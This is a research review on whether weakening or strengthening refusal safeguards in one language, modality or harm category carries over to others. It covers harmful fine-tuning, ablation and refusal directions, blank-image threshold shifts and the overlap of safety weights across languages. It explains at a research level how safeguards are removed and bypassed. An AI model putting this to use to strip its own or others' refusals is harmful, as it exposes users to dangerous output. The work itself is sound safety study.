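# Whether removing safeguards in one modality, language or harm category carries over to others

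## How multimodal models refuse, and what it means for a change to carry over

A multimodal language model takes in images, video or sound as well as text, and answers in text. The most widely studied kind is the vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text. Audio language models take in speech and text. Before release, developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Most of the examples in this safety training are text, and most are in English.

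Further training can weaken the resulting safeguard, on purpose or by accident, and so can direct changes to the model's internal computations. More safety training can strengthen it. Each such change starts with one language, one modality (the form of the input, such as text or speech) or one kind of harm, and researchers have begun to measure whether the effect carries over to others. If a change made with English text also alters how a model responds to a spoken request in Thai, its responses to the two kinds of input probably depend on a common safeguard, and one repair might restore both. If it does not, developers have to test and protect each form of input separately.

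### From image or sound to language model

Most multimodal models have three parts, which *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes for images. An encoder turns the image into a series of vectors. A projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model, called the backbone, then processes the converted vectors together with the written prompt and produces the answer.

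Speech takes the same route, though designs differ in how much of the sound they preserve. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) compared three audio models. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output through a small network, Qwen2.5-Omni passes it on almost unchanged, and Kimi-Audio removes fine detail about the speaker but keeps the content. People who fine-tune audio models typically freeze the encoder, so any loss of refusal after such training must come from changes in the backbone. This makes audio models convenient for locating the source of a change.

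Models also differ in when developers combine language and vision. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) describes the usual approach, late fusion, in which developers join a finished language model to a separately trained vision encoder. Native multimodal models learn from mixed data from the beginning, and *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a growing shift towards them. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists recent examples such as Kimi K3, whose developers trained the vision encoder from scratch, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

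Researchers disagree about which models are native and which are adapted. In *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, An, Lu and colleagues (2026) recognise two native designs: "mid-fusion", in which separate encoders feed a joint multimodal backbone, and "early fusion", in which one network handles all modalities without separate encoders. They count Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 as native. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify both families as adapted, because their developers attached a vision encoder to an existing language model. A claim that native models behave differently may therefore depend on which classification it uses.

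In either design, the model learns to refuse largely from text. Harmful images and recordings are much harder to collect than harmful sentences, so multimodal models typically get little safety training of their own and, as D'Incà and colleagues put it, inherit safety from the backbone. Inherited safety can work well. Before any fine-tuning, the three audio models that Roh and colleagues tested answered between 0.19% and 7.69% of the harmful spoken requests in a standard set, although none had been given audio-specific safety training. The likely reason is that the projector places a spoken request close enough to its written equivalent for the backbone to treat the two alike. Where the match is poor, the model has no separate safety training to make it refuse.

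### Weakening and strengthening refusal

Developers usually train models for safety with either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate refusals they supply, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. Unlearning is narrower and aims to stop the model from producing a chosen kind of content.

Harmful fine-tuning works in the opposite direction, by training the model further on harmful questions with harmful answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe it by the share of harmful examples in a user's training data. When that share is zero, it is benign fine-tuning, which can still weaken refusal as a side effect. In their experiments on a text model, training on harmful examples also made harmful answers to unseen questions more likely, which is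 a modest form of transfer between harmful texts of the same kind.

Researchers can also intervene on a model without training it. Ablation switches off a component or a pattern of activity to see what the model does without it, and steering adds to or subtracts from such a pattern while the model runs.

Fine-tuning alters many of the backbone's weights at once, so an effect that spreads from English to Thai might reflect either damage to a common safeguard or a general increase in compliance. Ablation is more precise, but its results depend on how well the search identified the target. Li and colleagues repeat their search for safety-relevant neurons after silencing each batch, because backup neurons can take over from those already switched off. A researcher who stopped after one round could mistake a backup for a separate mechanism.

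### The refusal direction

Much of the work on internals uses a single quantity. As the backbone processes a request, each of its layers holds a vector, often several thousand numbers long, that represents the model's current state. The refusal direction at a layer ℓ is the average state on requests that the model refuses minus the average state on requests that it accepts:

$$r^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h^{(\ell)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h^{(\ell)}(x)$$

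Here R is the set of refused requests, A is the set of accepted ones, and h(x) is the state on request x, usually taken just before the answer begins. If states had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) for refused requests and (1, 1) for accepted ones, the direction would be (3, 0), so refusal would show up only in the first number. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) introduced this use of the method, showing that text refusals can be steered along one such direction.

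The direction depends on how R and A are chosen. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. D'Incà and colleagues kept only harmful requests that the model had refused and harmless ones that it had accepted. In both methods, the two sets differ in harmfulness as well as in the model's response, so the direction may mix harmfulness with refusal. Roh and colleagues avoided this by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, but models that refuse most harmful requests leave few answered ones to average. Qwen2.5-Omni refused 519 requests and answered one, so the average for answered requests came from a single prompt.

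D'Incà and colleagues found that images in Gemma 3 produced states with a large component along the text refusal direction, whether or not the pictures showed anything harmful, so part of what looks like refusal in that model only reflects the presence of an image. To remove this part, they subtracted the average state for plain, randomly coloured images, and harmful and harmless pictures then separated much better. Without such a correction, a test can miss a signal shared by text and images or falsely detect one.

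Refusals with different directions may still share a mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals and found that each had its own direction, but steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the groups share, plus features specific to each group that shape the style of the refusal.

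### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request because it didn't detect the harm, or because it detected the harm but answered anyway. These two failures look the same in the model's output but need different fixes.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper on text models, gives causal evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are distinct steps. At the last word of the user's instruction, the model's states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, a few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. When models were asked whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, pushing their state along a "harmfulness direction" changed the answer from no to yes, whereas pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no.

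In a comment on the forum post for *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader pointed out that the experiment's plotted "refusal rate" counted answering "No" to a question as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that their refusal direction may produce only the words typical of refusals, not a real refusal. Harmfulness and refusal are still separate in this account, but the refusal direction is less well understood than its name suggests.

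Later work supports the distinction between recognizing harm and refusing it. *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, report that recognition and refusal are separable in vision-language models too. Roh and colleagues argue that audio models still detect harmful speech after benign fine-tuning but stop refusing it. Their evidence that the models stop refusing is better than their evidence that the models still detect harm, because a frozen encoder guarantees that information about harm still reaches the backbone, but not that the backbone still treats it as a sign of harm.

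### Three hypotheses

Li and colleagues ask whether the backbone uses the same safety neurons for text and images or a separate mechanism for images. The same question applies to languages and kinds of harm. Because recognition and refusal are separate, a third possibility is that the model recognises harm separately in each kind of input but uses one refusal step for all of them. Some evidence from text supports this. According to *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, which might explain why fine-tuning on one kind of harm can loosen refusal of others.

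| Hypothesis | Harmful fine-tuning in one form | Safety training in one form | Refusal direction taken from one form |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism for all inputs | Violations rise in every form | Violations fall in every form | Steers refusal in every form |
| A mechanism for each modality or language | Violations rise only in the treated form | Violations fall only in the treated form | Steers refusal only in its own form |
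| Shared refusal, separate recognition | Violations rise in every form, if the damage is to refusal | Violations fall mainly where the model learns to recognise harm | Steers refusal in every form, though a harmfulness direction may not |

Harmful fine-tuning alone therefore cannot distinguish a single mechanism from shared refusal with separate recognition, because the damage would spread in both cases. It would be evidence for the second if safeguards could easily be removed for every form of input by targeting one, but developers had to build them separately for each. If the damage doesn't spread, the mechanisms may be separate, or there may be a shared mechanism that the forms of input left out of fine-tuning hardly activated beforehand. The real arrangement may also lie between these cases, as the common core and group-specific features in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language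 Models* suggest.

### The transfer ratio

The violation rate, also called the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. The transfer ratio is the change in violation rate on untreated inputs divided by the change on treated inputs. It expresses the spread of an effect as one number, which makes experiments easier to compare.

In an invented example, harmful fine-tuning in one language raises the violation rate in that language from 5% to 65%, an increase of 60 percentage points. In a second language, which the training data did not include, the rate rises from 8% to 50%, an increase of 42 points. The ratio of the second increase to the first is 42/60, or 0.7. A ratio of 1 means that the effect carried over in full, 0 means that it did not carry over, and a negative value means that the two violation rates moved in opposite directions. The same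 calculation works for safety training, where both rates normally fall.

The ratio misleads when either rate has little room to change. Suppose the second language had started at 60%. Even if the model ended up answering every harmful request, the rate would rise by only 40 points and the ratio would be at most 0.67. Safety training has the same problem when violations are already rare. If they drop from 60% to 10% in the treated language and from 4% to zero in the other, the ratio is 0.08, although the untreated language has no violations left. A very heavy treatment can also inflate the ratio. If it pushes both languages to 100%, the ratio is near 1 and hides any difference that a lighter treatment would have shown.

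Working in log odds (the logarithm of violations divided by non-violations) helps with part of this, because it gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. The score for the invented case barely changes, from 0.70 to 0.69. But a second language that goes from 60% to 95% scores 0.58 in percentage points and 0.71 in log odds. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a paired version, which compares how many requests switch from answer to refusal with how many switch from refusal to answer. No formula can recover an effect once a rate has reached 0% or 100%.

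Baselines are sometimes high because some of the "harmful" requests are not harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 such prompts on which unattacked models had violation rates of 31% to 52%, and over 80% in some categories. One of the prompts asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one clearly broke the provider's policy. Harmless prompts make a real change look smaller. If three in ten prompts in the untreated category are harmless and always get an answer, a true rise from 5% to 65% appears as a rise from 33.5% to 75.5%, which is 42 points instead of 60. If the treated category also rose by 60 points, the transfer was complete, but the ratio of the two measured rises would be only 0.7.

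Results also depend on how violations are counted. Some studies count a request as a violation if any one of many sampled answers is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. With that many attempts, the scores in almost any comparison would be close to 100%, making differences hard to detect.

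### What counts as a refusal

All of these figures depend on judging, thousands of times, whether an answer is a refusal. The method that needs the least computation searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) notes that this method misses refusals in unusual wording and can count an answer as a refusal when it contains a stock phrase but complies. Phrase matching also does not show whether an answer is harmful or coherent, which is why Arditi and colleagues reported a separate safety score from a classifier. Other researchers use a language model as judge or combine methods. Li and colleagues match keywords first and then have GPT-4o re-examine the answers that appear to comply.

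A list of phrases used to detect refusals has to match the language of the answers. An English list would find hardly any refusals in Thai answers. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) selected the typical opening words of a refusal separately for each language. Judge models don't need a phrase list, but they can also misidentify refusals. In a multilingual exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that human and model judges agreed on whether an answer was acceptable in 97% of tasks, but disagreed in 8% on whether it was a refusal. In one case, an answer in French stated that it could not reveal a password but also gave the password away. The judge model ruled that the password had stayed secret because of the stated refusal.

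Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight common evaluators to the same answers from two text models. On 1,040 answers that one of the researchers had also labelled by hand, the evaluators' violation rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models. Keyword matching detects only whether the model declined. Other evaluators assess whether the answer does what the request demanded, or whether the text itself is unsafe. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation and missed most violations of that kind, but it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A study that used such a tool to measure transfer between kinds of harm could report no spread to misinformation simply because the tool has no category for it.

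A judge's errors usually vary across settings, which matters more than a uniform error would. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as t·v + f·(1 − v), where v is the true violation rate, t is the share of real violations the judge catches and f is the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flags. The measured change from before to after treatment therefore equals the true change multiplied by (t − f). If that factor is 0.9 in English and 0.6 in another language, complete transfer appears as a ratio of 0.67.

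The subtraction also assumes that the judge errs equally often before and after the treatment, which may not be true. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) measured agreement between evaluators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between keyword matching and a safety classifier fell from 0.73 on original models to 0.40 on altered ones, while two judge models agreed at 0.82. Changing the evaluator usually doesn't erase a large effect, but it often erases a difference as small as that between ratios of 0.6 and 0.8.

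Even a perfect judge of harmful requests leaves out over-refusal, the refusal of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues bring it in with signal detection theory, a method for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. With H the share of harmful requests refused, F the share of harmless requests refused, and z the conversion of a share to the scale of a standard normal curve, the two measures are:

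$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

Here d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and c is the threshold for refusing, with higher values meaning fewer refusals. For example, a model might refuse 95% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones before fine-tuning, then 69% and 5% afterward. Violations rise from 5% to 31%, but d′ stays at 2.14 while c moves from −0.57 to 0.57, so the model distinguishes harmful requests as well as before and refuses less. If different forms of input share a refusal mechanism but rely on separate mechanisms for recognizing harm, changes in c should spread between them more readily than changes in d′. Researchers can test this using only the model's answers.

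## How unmodified models treat the same request in different forms

To measure transfer, researchers need a baseline for each form of input. Developers publish some baselines in system cards and model cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The published figures for languages are detailed and show small gaps. There are fewer figures for images, and outside researchers have found large differences there.

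### Refusal across languages

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has one of the most detailed breakdowns. Anthropic ran its prompts in seven languages and measured how often each model gave harmful answers to clearly harmful requests, and how often it refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. The table compares Opus 4.6 with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Language | Opus 4.6: harmful answers | Opus 4.6: over-refusal | Sonnet 4.5: harmful answers | Sonnet 4.5: over-refusal |
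|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% | 1.40% | 0.04% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% | 1.54% | 0.09% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% | 2.66% | 0.14% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% | 2.91% | 0.08% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% | 2.08% | 0.13% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% | 1.81% | 0.07% |

In every language, Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the harmful requests. Its violation rate was highest in English, usually the language with the most safety training. Sonnet 4.5 had its lowest rate in English and about twice as many violations in Korean. The language with the weakest safeguards can therefore differ between models, even those from the same company.

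Opus 4.6 also refused more harmless requests in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in the other four languages, which Anthropic attributed to a slightly different balance of caution. The signal detection measures d′ (how well the model tells harmful from harmless requests) and c (its refusal threshold) allow a rough check of that explanation. If every harmless answer to a harmful request counts as a refusal, d′ is about 5.0 in English and 5.3 in Arabic, while c is 0.15 in English and −0.36 in Arabic. The model separates the two kinds of request about equally well in both languages but refuses more readily in Arabic. These figures are only estimates, because some harmless answers redirect the user without refusing, and error rates are so low that a handful of answers can shift the result.

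More recent figures, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, are less detailed because they pool the same seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that the operator adds to every conversation), the model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service, it gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful requests and refused 0.34% of harmless ones. A pooled rate can hide a weak language, since if the prompts were divided equally, a language seven points below the other six would lower the total by only one point. The effect of the system prompt was also larger than any gap between languages in the table, so a fair comparison of languages has to keep it the same.

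### What developers report about images

Developers' figures for images are harder to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using disallowed requests that combine text and images. GPT-6 Astra generally gave safe responses more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its decline on hateful content was not statistically significant. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page on a website that collects benchmark results, lists second-hand scores of 93.5% to 100% for four older OpenAI models across six kinds of harm.

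Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports only changes from Gemini 3.0 Pro: +0.10 percentage points on text, +0.11 across languages and −0.33 on images. Such small changes give little indication of whether text and images started at the same level.

None of these figures compares the same request with and without an image. Anthropic found such a difference while training Opus 4.6. An early version refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic traced the problem to prompts containing images and reduced it in later training.

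### The effect of a blank image

Zhang and colleagues tested how a blank image affects refusal by sending each request twice, once as text alone and once with a plain white image that the request never mentioned. They used 17 open-weight vision-language models from nine families and tested five of them with reasoning mode both off and on, for a total of 22 model settings. The requests were all in English and came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. Of these, 655 were harmful and 1,319 were harmless but sounded risky. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

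The blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings (the 95% confidence interval excluded zero). Ten of these settings became stricter and seven looser. The table shows seven of the 17, with positive shifts meaning more refusals. The two LLaVA models are versions released with a safety dataset called VLGuard.

| Model | Threshold shift | Change in d′ | Harmful requests refused, text → blank image | Harmless requests refused, text → blank image |
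|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | +0.73 | −0.34 | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.69 | +0.02 | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.47 | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | +0.48 | +0.14 | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% |
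| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% |

Refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.5 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean and 24.4 for Pixtral-12B, but the results on harmless requests show that these drops reflect different changes. The LLaVA model also refused far fewer harmless requests, and its d′ hardly changed, so it refused less often overall but distinguished harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. Pixtral refused about as many harmless requests as before, and its d′ fell from 1.76 to about 1.0, so its refusals became a poorer guide to which requests were harmful.

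Most settings were closer to the LLaVA case. The threshold changed more than d′ did in 16 of the 22. In 14 settings, refusals of harmful and harmless requests both changed clearly, always in the same direction. But d′ also fell clearly in eight settings and rose clearly in three, so the threshold shift does not explain the whole effect.

The result was similar with a second judge model, whose judgments matched the first's on 95.3% of answers and showed clear shifts in 18 settings. In all 16 settings with a clear shift under both judges, the shift was in the same direction. Under a stricter statistical standard that accounts for making 22 comparisons, 16 of the original 17 shifts remained clear.

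Zhang and colleagues do not explain why some models become stricter and others looser. With the same weights, InternVL3.5-8B became slightly stricter with reasoning on and looser with it off, so the image encoder alone cannot determine whether a model becomes stricter or looser.

The image's content seems to matter little. Across the 22 settings, the shift produced by a single everyday photograph correlated at 0.97 with the shift produced by the blank image. In a second run covering 17 settings, 15 of which had shown a clear shift, changing the size or number of blank images never reversed the shift's direction. Replacing the image with neutral filler text of the same length had a much smaller effect, or the opposite one, in 11 of the 15 settings. In the other four, the filler moved the threshold about as far as the image did, or further, so the image's effect in those settings could be due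 simply to a longer prompt.

These results contradict the conclusion of Li and colleagues, based on ten models, that refusal depends primarily on the text of the request.

### Where the blank image acts

These models process a prompt from left to right, so an image placed after the request cannot change the model's internal states on the words of the request. The image came after the request in 19 of the settings, and the threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of them. The image must therefore affect refusal later, between the end of the request and the answer.

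In further tests on five models, Zhang and colleagues blocked every position after the image from using information from it. In MiMo-VL-7B-RL with reasoning off, the image had lowered refusals of harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%, and the block raised them to 96.0%. In Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the image had raised refusals of 100 harmless requests from 46 to 82, and the block reduced them to 55. The block also undid part of the shift in both LLaVA models, but the result for the fifth model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, was unclear.

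The researchers then measured each model's internal state along a refusal direction, at the last position before the answer. In three of the five models, the image had already shifted this state in line with the change in refusals. In the other two, the state had not shifted this way, although their refusals changed.

They also tested cause and effect in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Adding the average change that the image makes at that position to requests without an image raised refusals of 100 harmless requests from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from requests with the image lowered refusals from 81 to 64, while random changes of the same size had no clear effect. Changing a single internal state can thus reproduce about half of the image's effect in this model.

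This evidence is more consistent with a change in the final decision to refuse than with a failure to read the request. It does not show that recognition of harm is unaffected, because a model can reassess a request after reading it, and the researchers make no claim on that point. Because they counted refusals without grading the answers, the drop in refusals is an upper limit on the rise in harmful answers.

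### Languages and images combined

A model that refuses text requests at similar rates across languages may not do so when the requests take another form. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) gave three models the same harmful requests in seven languages, as text and through image input. For each combination, they averaged the results of three samples of 140 requests. The table gives the violation rate for image input minus the rate for text, in percentage points.

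| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +4 | −7 | +1 |
| Spanish | +9 | +2 | +1 |
| French | +12 | +4 | +3 |
| German | +17 | 0 | +3 |
| Czech | +14 | +15 | +20 |
| Slovenian | +19 | +17 | +20 |
| Valencian | +31 | +3 | +11 |

With text, GPT-4.1 mini had a violation rate of 1% or 2% in every language, so a text-only test would have shown almost uniform safeguards. With image input, the rate ranged from 5% in English to 32% in Valencian. The gaps between text and image input tended to be widest in Slovenian, Czech and Valencian, which are scarcer in training data than the other four languages. But Llama 4 Scout's violation rate in English fell from 11% with text to 4% with image input.

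Machine translation may have distorted some requests, but the text and image versions used the same translations, so errors are more likely to affect the level of violations in a language than the gap between text and image. A single judge model labelled all the answers, with only a subset checked by hand. In Slovenian, refusals fell slightly more than violations rose in all three models, which suggests that some requests that were no longer refused got harmless answers.

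Two effects could contribute to these gaps. Including an image may change how readily the model refuses, as it did in most of the settings Zhang and colleagues tested, and the model may also handle a request differently when it has to read it from an image. Sending the same request as text with a blank image attached would separate the two. Derner and Batistič did not include that condition, nor did they include harmless requests, which could show whether the model's threshold for refusing had moved.

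Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Curse* that weaknesses known from text also tend to appear in speech when a model represents spoken and written requests similarly.

### What comparisons of unmodified models cannot show

A low refusal rate in Slovenian does not show whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway. Testing harmless requests as well helps, because a drop in both refusal rates suggests that the model's threshold for refusing has shifted. But if only refusals of harmful requests drop, the model may have failed to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm but no longer reliably refuse. Telling these apart requires evidence from the model's internal workings.

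Differences in refusal rates before fine-tuning can also distort studies of its effects. LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean failed to refuse 38.2% of harmful requests when they were sent as text and 70.7% when they came with a blank image. A researcher who tested the model with text before fine-tuning and with images afterwards could mistake this 32.5-point gap for an effect of the training. Studies therefore need to test each form of input both before and after fine-tuning.

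Refusal rates in an unmodified model cannot show whether two forms of a request share a safeguard, even if every form is tested. Opus 4.6 refuses harmful requests almost equally well in English and Arabic, which could mean that one mechanism covers both languages or that training produced a separate, effective mechanism for each. Unequal rates are just as ambiguous, because a shared mechanism can have a different threshold for each form. In either case, the rates cannot be used to predict whether harmful fine-tuning that removed the safeguards in English would also remove them in Arabic.

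## Fine-tuning in one language and testing in others

A more direct way to find out whether two languages share a safeguard is to weaken it in one and test the other. Researchers have done this with text models by fine-tuning on harmful data and on benign data, and the results differ noticeably between the two.

### Harmful fine-tuning

*Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (Poppi, Yong and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that harmful fine-tuning carries over between languages. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on a small set of harmful questions and answers in one language, then tested them in English, Italian, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Bengali, Arabic and Tagalog. They repeated the experiment with translations of the same examples. An answer counted as a violation only if two judge models both flagged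 it.

Fine-tuning Qwen-2 in English raised violations almost as much in Chinese and Italian as in English. The last column gives the transfer ratio, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Test language | Before | After harmful fine-tuning in English | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0% | 50.8% | – |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.96 |
| Italian | 6.1% | 50.2% | 0.87 |
| Arabic | 3.4% | 42.5% | 0.77 |
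| Bengali | 9.0% | 40.0% | 0.61 |

Llama-3.1 gave similar results. After training in English, its violation rate rose from 1.0% to 58.4% in Italian, from 0.3% to 55.2% in Arabic and from 9.5% to 57.4% in Bengali. Training in other languages also weakened refusal in every language tested, and after training in Chinese, Qwen-2 had more violations in English than in Chinese. This is hard to explain if each language has its own refusal mechanism.

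The models kept most of their general ability, which Poppi and colleagues measured with a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. After training in English, Llama-3.1 fell from 66.3% to 65.7% in English and from 42.9% to 41.8% in Hindi. Qwen-2 improved slightly in English and Chinese but fell from 50.5% to 42.0% in Bengali. Bengali had the lowest transfer ratio, perhaps because the model had become worse at writing usable answers in it. The judges may also have missed more violations in Bengali than in English.

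### Which weights carry the effect

To explain the spread, Poppi and colleagues estimated which of the model's weights mattered. They scored each weight by multiplying how far fine-tuning had moved it by how sensitive harmful answers were to it in the original model:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left|\left(\theta_i^{\text{after}} - \theta_i^{\text{before}}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

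Here θ is a weight, D is a set of harmful questions and answers, and L(x) measures how unlikely the answer in example x is under the original model. A weight that moved by 0.001 and has a sensitivity of 5 scores 0.005, which is higher than the 0.002 for a weight that moved by 0.02 and has a sensitivity of 0.1. D can be in a different language from the training data, so the method can find which weights in a model trained on English matter for harmful answers in Italian.

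The researchers copied the fine-tuned values of the top 20% of weights into the original model. In English, this brought the violation rate close to that of the fully fine-tuned model.

They then compared the lists for different languages using the shared information ratio, which is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on one. Two lists that each held a random 20% of the weights would score 20%. In Qwen-2 trained on English, the English list shared 90.5% of its weights with the Italian list, 71.4% with the Chinese, 67.7% with the Bengali and 61.5% with the Arabic. All five lists shared 45.8% of their weights, or about 9% of the weights the method ranked.

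Copying this common core into the original model raised violations in all five languages, to between 20.0% and 31.7%. A small part of the model can therefore transfer some of the effect between languages, but not all of it. The core reproduced about two-thirds of the full rise in Bengali and just over a third in Italian.

### Does overlap mean a language-independent safeguard?

Poppi and colleagues concluded that the models store safety information in a "language-agnostic" form. As a baseline, they made a list of weights from harmless instructions. In Qwen-2, this list shared 36.2% of its weights with the English harmful list, which is more than chance but well below the overlap between harmful lists. The gap was smaller in Llama-3.1 trained on French or Hindi, where harmful lists shared 67% to 71% of their weights with each other and 51% to 53% with the harmless list.

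The baseline doesn't rule out two other explanations. One is that the lists overlap partly because every list from the same fine-tuned model is calculated using the same figures for how far each weight moved. In Llama-3.1 trained on English, the overlap was 98.9% for each of French, Hindi, Russian and Tagalog. The same figure for four very different languages suggests that these shared weight changes may dominate the score.

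The other is that the harmful lists come from translations of the same text, whereas the harmless instructions also cover different subjects. Some of the overlap may therefore reflect shared content. Comparing benign lists across languages would help test this. If the English and Italian benign lists also shared 90% of their weights, the overlap between harmful lists would be weak evidence about safety.

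Even within English, the weights identified as important for safety depend on the data used to find them. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four existing methods of finding these weights, though not the one above, on ten mostly English datasets. They measured overlap as the number of weights selected with all ten datasets divided by the number selected with any of them. For SNIP, a close relative of the scoring formula above, the overlap was 0.28–0.46, and it fell to 0.15–0.26 when they excluded weights that also mattered for harmless tasks. A set of weights may therefore look like a general safeguard when much of it handles ordinary language.

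Copying weights into a model gives better evidence than measuring how much the lists of weights overlap. Qwen-2 stayed safe in English after receiving the weights on the benign list, but not after receiving those common to two harmful lists. The harmful lists therefore identify weights that make the model unsafe. But these weights might hold a new tendency to comply that fine-tuning added, rather than the original safeguard.

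Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, tested the original safeguard in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B by switching off neurons, without fine-tuning. In each language, they looked for neurons that were important for handling harmful requests but not ordinary ones. Switching off each language's full set raised violation rates by 26 to 37 percentage points on average. Switching off only the neurons shared with English raised violation rates in the other languages by 6 to 12 points, compared with less than 2 points for random neurons. The shared set is smaller, so the two effects are not directly comparable, but the results fit a safeguard that is partly shared across languages and partly specific to each one.

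Comparing whole layers gives a similar result. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) strengthened and weakened each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many harmful requests in 18 languages still got safe answers. Layer 8 mattered in many languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch.

### Why freezing the weights does not protect the model

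If a small set of weights holds the safeguard, developers might protect it by freezing those weights during later training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tried this with neurons they had identified as critical for safety. Even when the training data was harmless, freezing preserved the safeguard only when there were ten training examples and more than half of the neurons were frozen. They suggested that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the frozen neurons.

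Poppi and colleagues looked for such pathways. They froze the common core, repeated the harmful fine-tuning and searched again for the weights that mattered. The new set did not overlap with the old one, but this proves little, because frozen weights do not change and so always score zero. Copying the new set into the original model was the informative test. The table gives the resulting violation rates for Qwen-2.

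| Test language | Original core copied | Replacement weights copied |
|---|---|---|
| English | 31.7% | 30.5% |
| Italian | 22.5% | 23.2% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 16.2% |
| Bengali | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| Arabic | 23.8% | 17.5% |

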